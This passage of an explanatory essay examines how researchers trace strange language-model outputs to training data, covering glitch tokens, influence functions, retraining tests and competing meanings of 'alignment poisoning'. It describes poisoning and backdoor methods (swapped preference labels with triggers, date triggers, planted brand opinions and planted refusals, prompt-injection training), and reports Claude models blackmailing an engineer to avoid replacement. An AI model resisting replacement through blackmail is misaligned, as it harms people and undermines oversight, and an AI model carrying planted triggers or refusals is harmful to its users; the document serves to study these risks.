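Small changes to copied text can also hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs whose variable names had changed. It worked well on excerpts of 7 tokens, but another method was much better on excerpts of more than 15, because each new name breaks up the matching text.

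### Where GPT-2's odd tokens came from

Text search works best on strings so rare that only a few sources could explain them. Lao Mein, a user of the forum LessWrong, traced dozens of GPT-2's glitch tokens in *Glitch Token Catalog*. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, so the catalog is based on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction. Lao Mein recorded which tokens appeared in each of its 20,610 files, then read the passages around the rare ones.

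The token "@#&" appeared in 25 files. In 24 of them it was part of a censored swear word and occurred no more than four times. The other file contained it 3,299 times, in a script for a Minecraft add-on. Another set of tokens consisted of the characters "ÃÂ", a common text-encoding error, repeated up to 64 times. Every run of 16 or more repeats came from one website.

Lao Mein found a source for every token on the list except "?????-" and a longer version of it, but some of the identifications are weaker than others. For example, "EStreamFrame" did not appear in any of the files, and Lao Mein identified it as part of a programming library after noticing that GPT-2 treated it as code.

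The token " practition" appeared in only 13 files, mostly in misspellings, although "practitioner" is an ordinary word. According to *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024), byte-pair encoding probably created " practition" as a step toward building " practitioner", which then replaced it in nearly all cases. *LiteToken* (2026) calls such leftovers "intermediate merge residues". They can be rare even if the developer builds the vocabulary from the same text that the model later trains on.

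A token's source explains why the token exists, but not necessarily what the model does with it. A commenter on the catalogue tested this with solid block characters, which are common in SCP stories, a genre of online horror fiction written as censored reports. When the commenter put these characters in the middle of some code, GPT-2 sometimes stopped writing code and began a story. In *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, Lao Mein inserted "ertodd", a fragment associated with cryptocurrency spam, into a sentence about Paris. One continuation stayed on topic, while another recommended Paris as a place to invest in cryptocurrencies.

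These are good examples of training text leading to off-topic output, because a reader could have guessed from the source what the model would write before anyone tried it. But there are only a few of them, from an old model, with no count of how often the effect occurred and no comparison with other unusual strings.

### Estimating influence

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. It can therefore connect an output to a document that shares no words with it.

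Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on training example $z$, and $f(\theta)$ the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the strange answer. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the standard formula:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta).$$

The last term shows how the example's loss changes with each parameter, and therefore which way training on the example moves the parameters. $H$, the Hessian, describes how the average loss curves around the current parameters, so its inverse accounts for how much the rest of the data limits that movement. The first term converts the resulting shift into a change in the answer's probability. With $N$ training examples, dividing the result by $N$ estimates the effect of adding another copy of $z$,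 and reversing the sign estimates the effect of removing it.

Suppose a model is a single number fitted to the data 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, with half the squared distance as its loss. The best fit is the average, 2. Here $H$ is 1, and the influence of the 10 on the fitted number is $10-2=8$. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower the average by $8/5=1.6$, to 0.4, but the true average without it is 0. The estimated change has the right direction but is too small, because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in the 10's weight to its complete removal.

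The bigger difficulty in a language model is the size of $H$, which has a row and a column for every parameter. The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied had 52 billion parameters, so its $H$ would have about 2.7 billion trillion entries. They made the calculation possible partly by treating the model's layers as independent.

They then looked for the pretraining text behind an assistant's statement that it did not want its users to shut it down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short phrases with the statement but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passages shared a theme with the statement but few words, and included a scene with the computer Hal from a science-fiction novel and a story about a man dying in the desert.

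Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match the results of actual retraining poorly. The formula assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, but developers rarely try to train language models that far. The scores are better understood as the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model. The researchers also searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and didn't cover fine-tuning.

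Later tests have given mixed results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. The model then complied with about 90% of harmful requests. Harmless examples alone had almost no effect, so the harmful ones were clearly responsible. When harmful examples made up half of the data, influence functions gave one of them the top score at least 92.5% of the time. When they made up 8%, this happened between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, no better than picking at random. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal activity on the output with its activity on each training example, was right 97.7% of the time.

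Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, chose their test cases by training small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, then keeping the facts that only the first model had learned. Of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for a fact, at most 35% mentioned both of the things it connects, such as Paris and France. Many of the others mentioned only one. Influence scoring did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86% on one, but on another it got 30% while a plain BM25 search got 100%. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also notes that BM25 beats methods of this type on some benchmarks and loses on others.

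The scores can still be useful for choosing groups of fine-tuning examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), models trained on high-scoring examples became more misaligned than models trained on low-scoring ones. The researchers couldn't convincingly explain why the high-scoring examples mattered more.

Scoring each document by the effect of removing it could miss poisoned documents, even if the scores were perfectly accurate. Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked with 250 planted documents. If it would still work with any 249 of them, then removing one has almost no effect, even though together they cause all of the gibberish.

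### Retraining without the suspected data

The strongest test is to remove the suspected data, retrain the model in the same way, and measure how often the strange output appears. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for a fault that nobody had planted. After preference optimisation, OLMo 2 nearly always refused harmful requests, but it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless condition, such as a 50-word limit.

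For each pair of preferred and rejected answers, the researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two. They looked for pairs whose difference resembled the change in the model's behaviour. Many of these pairs were mislabelled, with the answer that complied with a harmful request marked as preferred and the refusal marked as rejected. The developers had used GPT-4o to grade answers from 20 models, and it had evidently made some mistakes.

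Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the total, and repeated the preference optimisation. The rate of harmful answers fell by 63%, to 2.9%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead of removing them, the rate fell by 78%. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by other methods worked less well, so the improvement didn't come only from having less data. This is strong evidence that accidental errors in training data can cause a specific fault, but the output was fluent and harmful, not incoherent or off-topic.

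Retraining a model without the suspect data can also be misleading. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that if an attacker planted 500 documents and the developer found and removed only half of them, the model would still produce gibberish. The developer might then wrongly conclude that the removed documents were harmless. Removing data can also change outputs indirectly. In an example from Sindlinger and colleagues, a model names the right Czech capital only after the sentences about Warsaw are removed from its training data, because Warsaw is no longer a competing answer.

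*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that training twice on the same data can produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. A fair comparison therefore needs several runs with the suspected data and several without. *LoRIF* (2026) describes measuring the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a small GPT-2 model's training data. With 50 random starting points, this took 2,550 training runs.

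Reinforcement learning makes the cause even harder to find, because the model trains on its own attempts. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that in such cases, removing one example also changes later data. To test whether a reward caused the strange output, a developer would have to let the retrained model write its own attempts rather than reuse the old ones.

### What each cause predicts

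| Test | Skewed association | Unfamiliar input | Unlucky draw | Faulty software or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the input again | Recurs at a steady rate | Usually recurs | Rarely recurs | May recur for days, then stop |
| Remove the instructions | Persists, unless they contain the cue | Persists | No clear change | Stops if the instructions are at fault |
| Run the same weights elsewhere | Persists | Persists | Still rare | Stops if the software is at fault |
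| Reword the input or split its tokens differently | Persists, unless the change removes the cue | Stops when the wording is familiar | No clear change | Usually persists |
| Search the training text | Similar contexts lead to similar output | Little text resembles the input | No pattern | No pattern |
| Estimate influence | High scores for one kind of document | Scores spread over loosely related text | No pattern | No pattern |
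| Retrain without the suspected data | Becomes rarer | No improvement | No change | No change |

These are tendencies, and the influence row is the least certain. If the suspected cause is a reward, the developer has to retrain without that reward instead.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose someone asks an openly available model how to clean a tent made by "Nordvexx", and the answer ends with a casino advert. Before running any tests, the user puts the probability of a software or instruction fault at 40%, an unlucky draw at 30%, a skewed association at 20% and unfamiliar input at 10%. The brand and all the numbers here are invented.

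The user then makes three observations:

- The advert appears in most of 20 new attempts.
- It also appears when another company runs the same weights without any system instructions.
- It still appears after the user changes "Nordvexx" to "Nord Vex".

The table gives the probability of each observation under each cause, given the earlier observations. Each cause's final probability is the product of the numbers in its row, divided by the sum of all four rows' products.

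| Cause | Before | Recurs | Recurs elsewhere | Survives the new spelling | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed association | 20% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 87% |
| Unfamiliar input | 10% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 7% |
| Unlucky draw | 30% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | Under 0.1% |
| Faulty software or instructions | 40% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 6% |

For the skewed association, the product is $0.20\times0.60\times0.90\times0.70=0.0756$, and the four products add up to about 0.0873.

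If the new spelling had stopped the advert, unfamiliar input would have become the most likely cause, at 63%, and the probability of a skewed association would have fallen to 36%. If the advert had never reappeared in the first place, the probability of a skewed association would have dropped from 20% to about 12% after that one test.

Even at 87%, the user couldn't identify a document or tell whether anyone had planted one. They would still need to search the training data for casino adverts near text about tents or unfamiliar brands, and ideally retrain the model without those adverts.

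### How much proof is enough

Researchers disagree about whether anything short of retraining can show that particular data caused an output. The strict view is that only retraining can, because attribution is supposed to identify causes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the goal as finding causal influence rather than similar wording, and uses full retraining to check its faster method. On the strict view, a matching passage or a high influence score only suggests which data to remove before retraining.

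The argument for accepting indirect evidence is that retraining is usually impractical. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that checking its attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours. Grosse and colleagues treat influence scores as important evidence even though the scores match retraining results poorly. And when one website contains every long run of "ÃÂ" in the available data, retraining GPT-2 without that site would add little evidence that the site explains the token.

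Agreement between indirect tests is stronger evidence when the tests make different mistakes. A text search and an influence score may both favour documents that share words with the output, especially in small models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Agreement between a text search and a change of servers is stronger evidence because the two tests have little in common. Indirect evidence seems good enough to trace a rare string to its source, but it is much weaker for showing that certain documents caused a general tendency to write nonsense, because many other parts of the training could have the same effect.

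Outsiders usually can't run the strongest test on closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they would need the training data, the training software and a copy of the model from before the suspected stage. Xiao and Aranguri say they chose OLMo 2 because OLMo models are the only recent, competitive ones whose developers release all of this. Outsiders could add similar documents to an open model's training data to show that such data can cause the fault, but this wouldn't show that it did so in the closed model.

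Users of a closed model can still resend and reword their input. They can sometimes query the model without the assistant's usual instructions, or through another company's platform. The developer can do much more, but outsiders have to rely on what it chooses to publish, as with OpenAI's audit of the goblins.

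## What alignment poisoning could mean

Alignment usually means making a model behave as people want, which happens mostly in post-training. "Alignment poisoning" has no settled definition, and researchers use similar words for different things. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) is about attackers who tamper with post-training data. In *The Poison of Alignment* (2023), Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues use "poison" to mean the developer's own safety examples. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), TurnTrout worries about ordinary text that describes dangerous AI. The phrase is also used more loosely for any skewed association that makes a model incoherent.

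Each meaning involves different data and predicts a different kind of output, so evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

### Corrupted post-training data

Alignment poisoning most literally means deliberately corrupting post-training data. Much of this data consists of preference pairs, each a question with two answers and a label showing which is better. Developers may get these pairs from crowd workers, users or other companies, any of whom could swap some labels or add pairs of their own.

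Preference training gives each answer a score. Let $d$ be how much higher the better answer scores than the worse one. The usual assumption is that a labeller picks the better answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. If somebody swaps a share $s$ of the labels, the average loss per pair is

$$(1-s)\log(1+e^{-d}) + s\log(1+e^{d}), \qquad \text{which is lowest at } d = \log\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

With 5% of the labels swapped, $d$ is about 2.9, so the model still learns to prefer the better answer, though less strongly. At 50% it has no preference, and it learns to prefer the worse answer only above 50%.

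A trigger makes the same number of swaps far more effective. If a certain phrase appears in every question with a swapped label and in no other question, then $s$ is 100% for questions with the phrase and 0% for the rest. The model learns to prefer the worse answer whenever the phrase appears, and no clean example contradicts this.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models this way in *PoisonBench*. In one set of experiments, they swapped labels in 5% of the pairs to damage one quality at a time, with the question "What do you think?" as the trigger. An automated scorer rated the answers, and the table shows how many points lower the ratings were than those of a model trained on clean data.

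| Quality attacked | Smallest drop among the 22 models | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 21.2 | 57.7 |
| Following instructions | 15.3 | 47.5 |
| Truthfulness | 1.9 | 20.1 |
| Honesty | 0.2 | 11.6 |

Without the trigger, each model's ratings changed by less than 1.5 points on average. An answer that doesn't follow instructions may be off-topic or just too long, and the ratings don't distinguish between the two. Gibberish is unlikely, because the rejected answers that the models learned to prefer were mostly readable text.

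The trigger can be something as ordinary as the current year. In another experiment, the poisoned questions gave the year as 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones gave it as 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the earlier years and 27 for the later ones. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although neither year had appeared in this training. A planted behaviour could therefore begin on a particular date, without users doing anything unusual.

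Fu and colleagues also poisoned 3% of the data so that a trigger would make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. On average, the trigger made Qwen-1.5-14B mention them 82 percentage points more often, but Yi-1.5-9B less than one point more often. Larger models were more vulnerable in some model families and less so in others.

The researchers found that the logarithm of a name's frequency rises roughly in a straight line with the share of poisoned data. Their fitted lines seem to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies mentions by about 4, so 0.1% would raise them by only about 15%. The lines also fit some results poorly. For Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B with 3% poison, the line predicts a frequency of about 6%, but the main results show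 about 65%.

### Direct preference optimisation and reward models

Developers can use preference pairs to train a reward model, which scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the pairs to adjust the language model's probabilities without a reward model. In both cases, ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{d/b}$, where $b$ is the restraint from the goblin calculation. If swapped labels make $d$ equal to −1, the odds of the better answer fall by a factor of 7.4 when $b$ is 0.5, and by a factor of 22,000 when $b$ is 0.1.

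Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* that poison does work better when $b$ is smaller. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, was enough to make a DPO model give harmful answers after a trigger, while training with a reward model required at least 4%.

This comparison makes DPO look more fragile than it is. The 4% comes from an earlier study by Rando and Tramèr, and the 0.5% applies only to pairs chosen for their strong effect on the model. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. With 0.5% poison, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 when the pairs were selected but only 2.26 when they were random, about the same as with 0.1%. Random pairs had to make up 4% of the data to reach 3.43. Poisoning DPO with random pairs therefore takes about the same share of the data as poisoning a reward model. Selecting pairs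 made the poison more effective against DPO, but Rando and Tramèr's attempt at selection didn't do so against a reward model.

The most effective pairs also depend on the model. Those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, so an attacker who doesn't know which model a developer will train may do little better than choosing pairs at random. Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. Selected pairs making up 25% of the data had about the same effect as random pairs making up 50%, which is roughly in line with the calculation for swapped labels.

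### Planted brands and planted refusals

An attacker who adds new text instead of swapping labels may not need a trigger. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao et al., 2024) added pairs in which the preferred answer praised or criticised a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. These pairs made up 1% to 5% of the data. The resulting reward models scored an answer with the planted opinion above the original preferred answer 80% to 95% of the time. In most experiments, one round of reinforcement learning doubled how often the language model expressed the opinion, and further rounds usually increased it again.

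Such a small amount of poison may have been enough because clean answers rarely mention Coca-Cola, so few clean pairs contradict the planted ones. The effect resembles the goblins, except that it was deliberate. A soft-drink advert in an unrelated answer is fairly close to off-topic output, though the rest of the answer would be readable and might still address the question.

The attack in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* could produce a more complete change of subject. It trains a model to abandon its original instruction when later text contains a conflicting one. Someone who asked for a summary of a web page might get a fluent response to a command hidden in the page. The response would look off-topic to the user. Deleting the hidden command should prevent the change of subject.

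Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, made models refuse harmless questions about chosen topics. When planted refusals made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, Llama2-7B refused an average of 68% of questions about those topics. At 12%, the four models tested refused about 88% to 91% of these questions, but only about 2% of questions about other topics. In a medical chatbot, poisoning 1% of the training data produced a 23-percentage-point gap between how often the model answered patients from a targeted ethnic group and how often it answered others.

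Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusals are easy to plant because a safety-trained model can already refuse and only has to learn to do so in new situations. But they trained for 100 passes through the data, far more than usual, so the same amount of poison might have less effect in ordinary fine-tuning.

A refusal is readable and doesn't drift to another subject. It is off-topic only in the broadest sense, because it leaves the question unanswered. A user would probably blame an overcautious safety policy instead of poisoned data.

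### Safety examples that lower ability

Bekbayev and colleagues use "poison" for training examples that developers include on purpose. In 2023, they collected conversations from their own chatbot app, combined them with a public dataset, and removed answers in which the assistant was reluctant to give the requested information. This cut the data by about a third. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each version and compared the scores.

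| Test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with the reluctant answers | Fine-tuned without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

Bekbayev and colleagues conclude that alignment lowers performance by 4% to 33%. The 33% is the relative difference between solving 15 and 20 of the 164 problems in HumanEval. Even when trained without the reluctant answers, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original on programming and reading, which suggests that something else in the data also did harm. The researchers didn't remove a random third of the data for comparison, so they can't show that the reluctant answers caused the whole difference.

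Later experiments are less alarming, although none repeats this one. Al Mamun and colleagues added many more refusals than developers normally use, and the models still answered nearly all questions about other topics. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data, which reduced average scores on seven tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports no significant loss of ability when the company trained a larger model on similar documents. Neither project tested how refusals affect ability, but both suggest that training for good behaviour can reduce ability only slightly, if at all.

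If safety examples do lower ability, users should see more mistakes and needless refusals. The 2023 result provides no evidence that they would also see gibberish, and the researchers had already removed low-quality chats, many of them mostly nonsense, before making the two datasets.

### Text about misaligned AI

TurnTrout is the pen name of Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher (not the Edward Turner behind the bad-advice datasets). In March 2025 he published a hypothesis, called self-fulfilling misalignment, that a model trained to predict text about AI systems with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. The model would learn to associate "AI" with deception and resistance to being shut down, and later behave that way when its instructions say that it is an AI assistant. Science fiction and AI safety research already contain such text, so nobody has to plant it.

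Turner's evidence included the high influence score that Grosse and colleagues found for the Hal scene. Bronson Schoen commented on the post that the story of the man in the desert scored second highest, so a model could learn about self-preservation without any stories about AI. Others objected that a capable model would discover deception anyway. Turner replied that knowing about deception is different from learning that AI systems deceive. He still describes self-fulfilling misalignment as "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

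Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test on pretraining. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added invented articles and stories, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced a choice. The AI systems acted well in the text added for one model and badly in the text added for the other. The researchers then gave all four models situations with two possible actions and counted how often each chose the harmful one.

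| Pretraining text | Questions that the invented documents were based on | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the harmful action 50% of the time, so 51% is weak evidence that stories about bad AI make a model malicious. Stories about good AI had a stronger effect, making harmful choices much rarer even on questions with no matching documents. The filtered model is the best evidence for Turner's hypothesis, because the filter removed text that people had actually written. But the filter removed discussion of AI in general, so the result can't be attributed to the negative stories alone.

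The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Contrary to the hypothesis, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. However, when they added the stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training.

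OpenAI tried the same kinds of documents on a model similar in size to its o4-mini. It added about 340 million tokens of them between pretraining and post-training, then trained the model by reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. The documents had the expected effect on the questions Tice and colleagues used, but it was smaller. In more realistic conversations and tasks, stories about good AI did not consistently lead to better behaviour than stories about bad AI, and on one test they led to worse behaviour. OpenAI concludes that the effect is "trumped by the effect of more RL".

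The two results don't directly contradict each other, because OpenAI used far fewer invented documents, a different model and more demanding tests. But it's unclear when reinforcement learning should erase what a model learned in pretraining. According to the formula for the goblins, reward changes the odds between two behaviours only if one earns more reward than the other. If honesty and deception are rewarded equally, the odds from pretraining should stay the same. Yet OpenAI rewarded its model for mathematics and code, and most of the model's alignment scores still improved during training. Shared parameters could explain this, but OpenAI hasn't shown how it happened.

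The AI Futures Project's *against misalignment as self fulfilling* predicts that stories will matter less as developers use more computing power for post-training. The group admits that it knows of no formal argument linking a training stage's share of the computing power to how much that stage shapes a model's values.

Anthropic has offered the best-known real case. In tests with a fictional company, some of its earlier models blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of runs to avoid being replaced. Anthropic said in a May 2026 statement, reproduced by Dataconomy, that it believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil, and that its post-training at the time made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done this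 in testing, and that training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's principles helped.

The improvement shows that added text can help, but not that the old stories caused the problem, because good examples can correct bad behavior whatever its cause. Anthropic would have to train a model without the stories to test its explanation.

Blackmail is coherent output, and so were the choices in Tice and colleagues' test, where the models couldn't write anything incoherent. The closest thing to off-topic output is in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, quoted in a comment under Turner's post. An early version of the model sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", an invented chicken company from the researchers' earlier experiments on misaligned AI, or to other fictional details from those experiments. A specific set of documents probably caused these references, but they were false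 details rather than nonsense.

### What a mechanism has to specify

In its loose sense, "alignment poisoning" means that skewed associations made a model incoherent. This explanation is too easy to satisfy. It fits gibberish, a lottery slogan or a sudden change of subject equally well, and a normal answer doesn't count against it, because the right context may not have come up. To describe a mechanism that somebody could test, the claim has to specify six things:

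- **Source:** the documents, labels or reward that skewed the model.
- **Training stage:** when the model learned from them.
- **Learned association:** which context became linked to which continuation.
- **Activating condition:** what has to be in the input for the association to matter.
- **Predicted output:** what the model will then write, stated before anyone looks.
- **Change on removal:** how much rarer that output becomes after retraining without the source.

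The invented casino example meets all six requirements. The source is 100 copies of a spam page, the stage is pretraining, and the association is between "add two cups of" and "casino". The activating condition is the phrase "add two cups of". The model should write "casino" after it about half the time, and deleting the pages should reduce that rate to zero.

| Requirement | Corrupted post-training data | Safety examples that lower ability | Text about misaligned AI | Skewed associations that cause incoherence |
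|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Swapped labels or planted answers | Refusals and reluctant answers | Fiction, news and research about dangerous AI | Unspecified |
| Training stage | Post-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Mostly pretraining | Unspecified |
| Learned association | A phrase or topic with a worse, biased or refusing answer | Ordinary requests with unhelpful answers | "AI assistant" with harmful behaviour | Some context with nonsense |
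| Activating condition | The phrase or topic, or ordinary questions in some attacks | None stated | A situation like those in the text | Unspecified |
| Predicted output | Fluent but harmful, biased or unhelpful answers | Lower test scores and needless refusals | Fluent harmful choices | Incoherent or off-topic text of any kind |
| Change on removal | Clean training avoids the behaviour | Scores rose in one comparison of unequal datasets | Filtering helped in one small model | No general test possible without a source |

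Corrupted post-training data is the only meaning of "alignment poisoning" that meets all six requirements, mainly because researchers planted the data and trained clean models for comparison. The evidence about misaligned AI meets most of them, but it is still weak on removal because the clearest test used a small model and a broad filter.

The loose meaning of alignment poisoning does not hold as a general claim, but it can hold in particular cases. A pretraining backdoor that produces gibberish meets every requirement. The gambling phrases in Codex's output are recognisable and plausibly come from spam in the training data, but nobody has established what triggers them or retrained the model without the spam.

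### A narrow definition

Alignment poisoning, in the narrowest definition that the evidence supports, means deliberately adding or altering post-training data so that, under a stated condition, the model behaves in a way its developer didn't intend. The definition also requires that the same training without those changes would not produce that behaviour.

"Deliberate" excludes the mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2, which were accidental contamination, and science fiction, whose writers weren't trying to change a model. It also makes the term hard to apply to an unexplained answer, because you can't tell intent from the output. "Post-training" excludes planted web pages, which are already called pretraining poisoning. This boundary is partly for convenience, since planted pretraining text can also damage a model's alignment. Safety examples don't qualify either, because developers include them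 on purpose. Nor does the accidental bonus for goblins, which was a faulty reward that nobody planted.

The definition covers both fluent and incoherent output. Swapped labels and planted refusals produce readable text, but the single poisoned example that made GPT-4o repeat itself up to its output limit would also count. A user who calls an incoherent answer "alignment poisoning" in this sense is accusing somebody of corrupting the post-training data, and would need evidence about that data.
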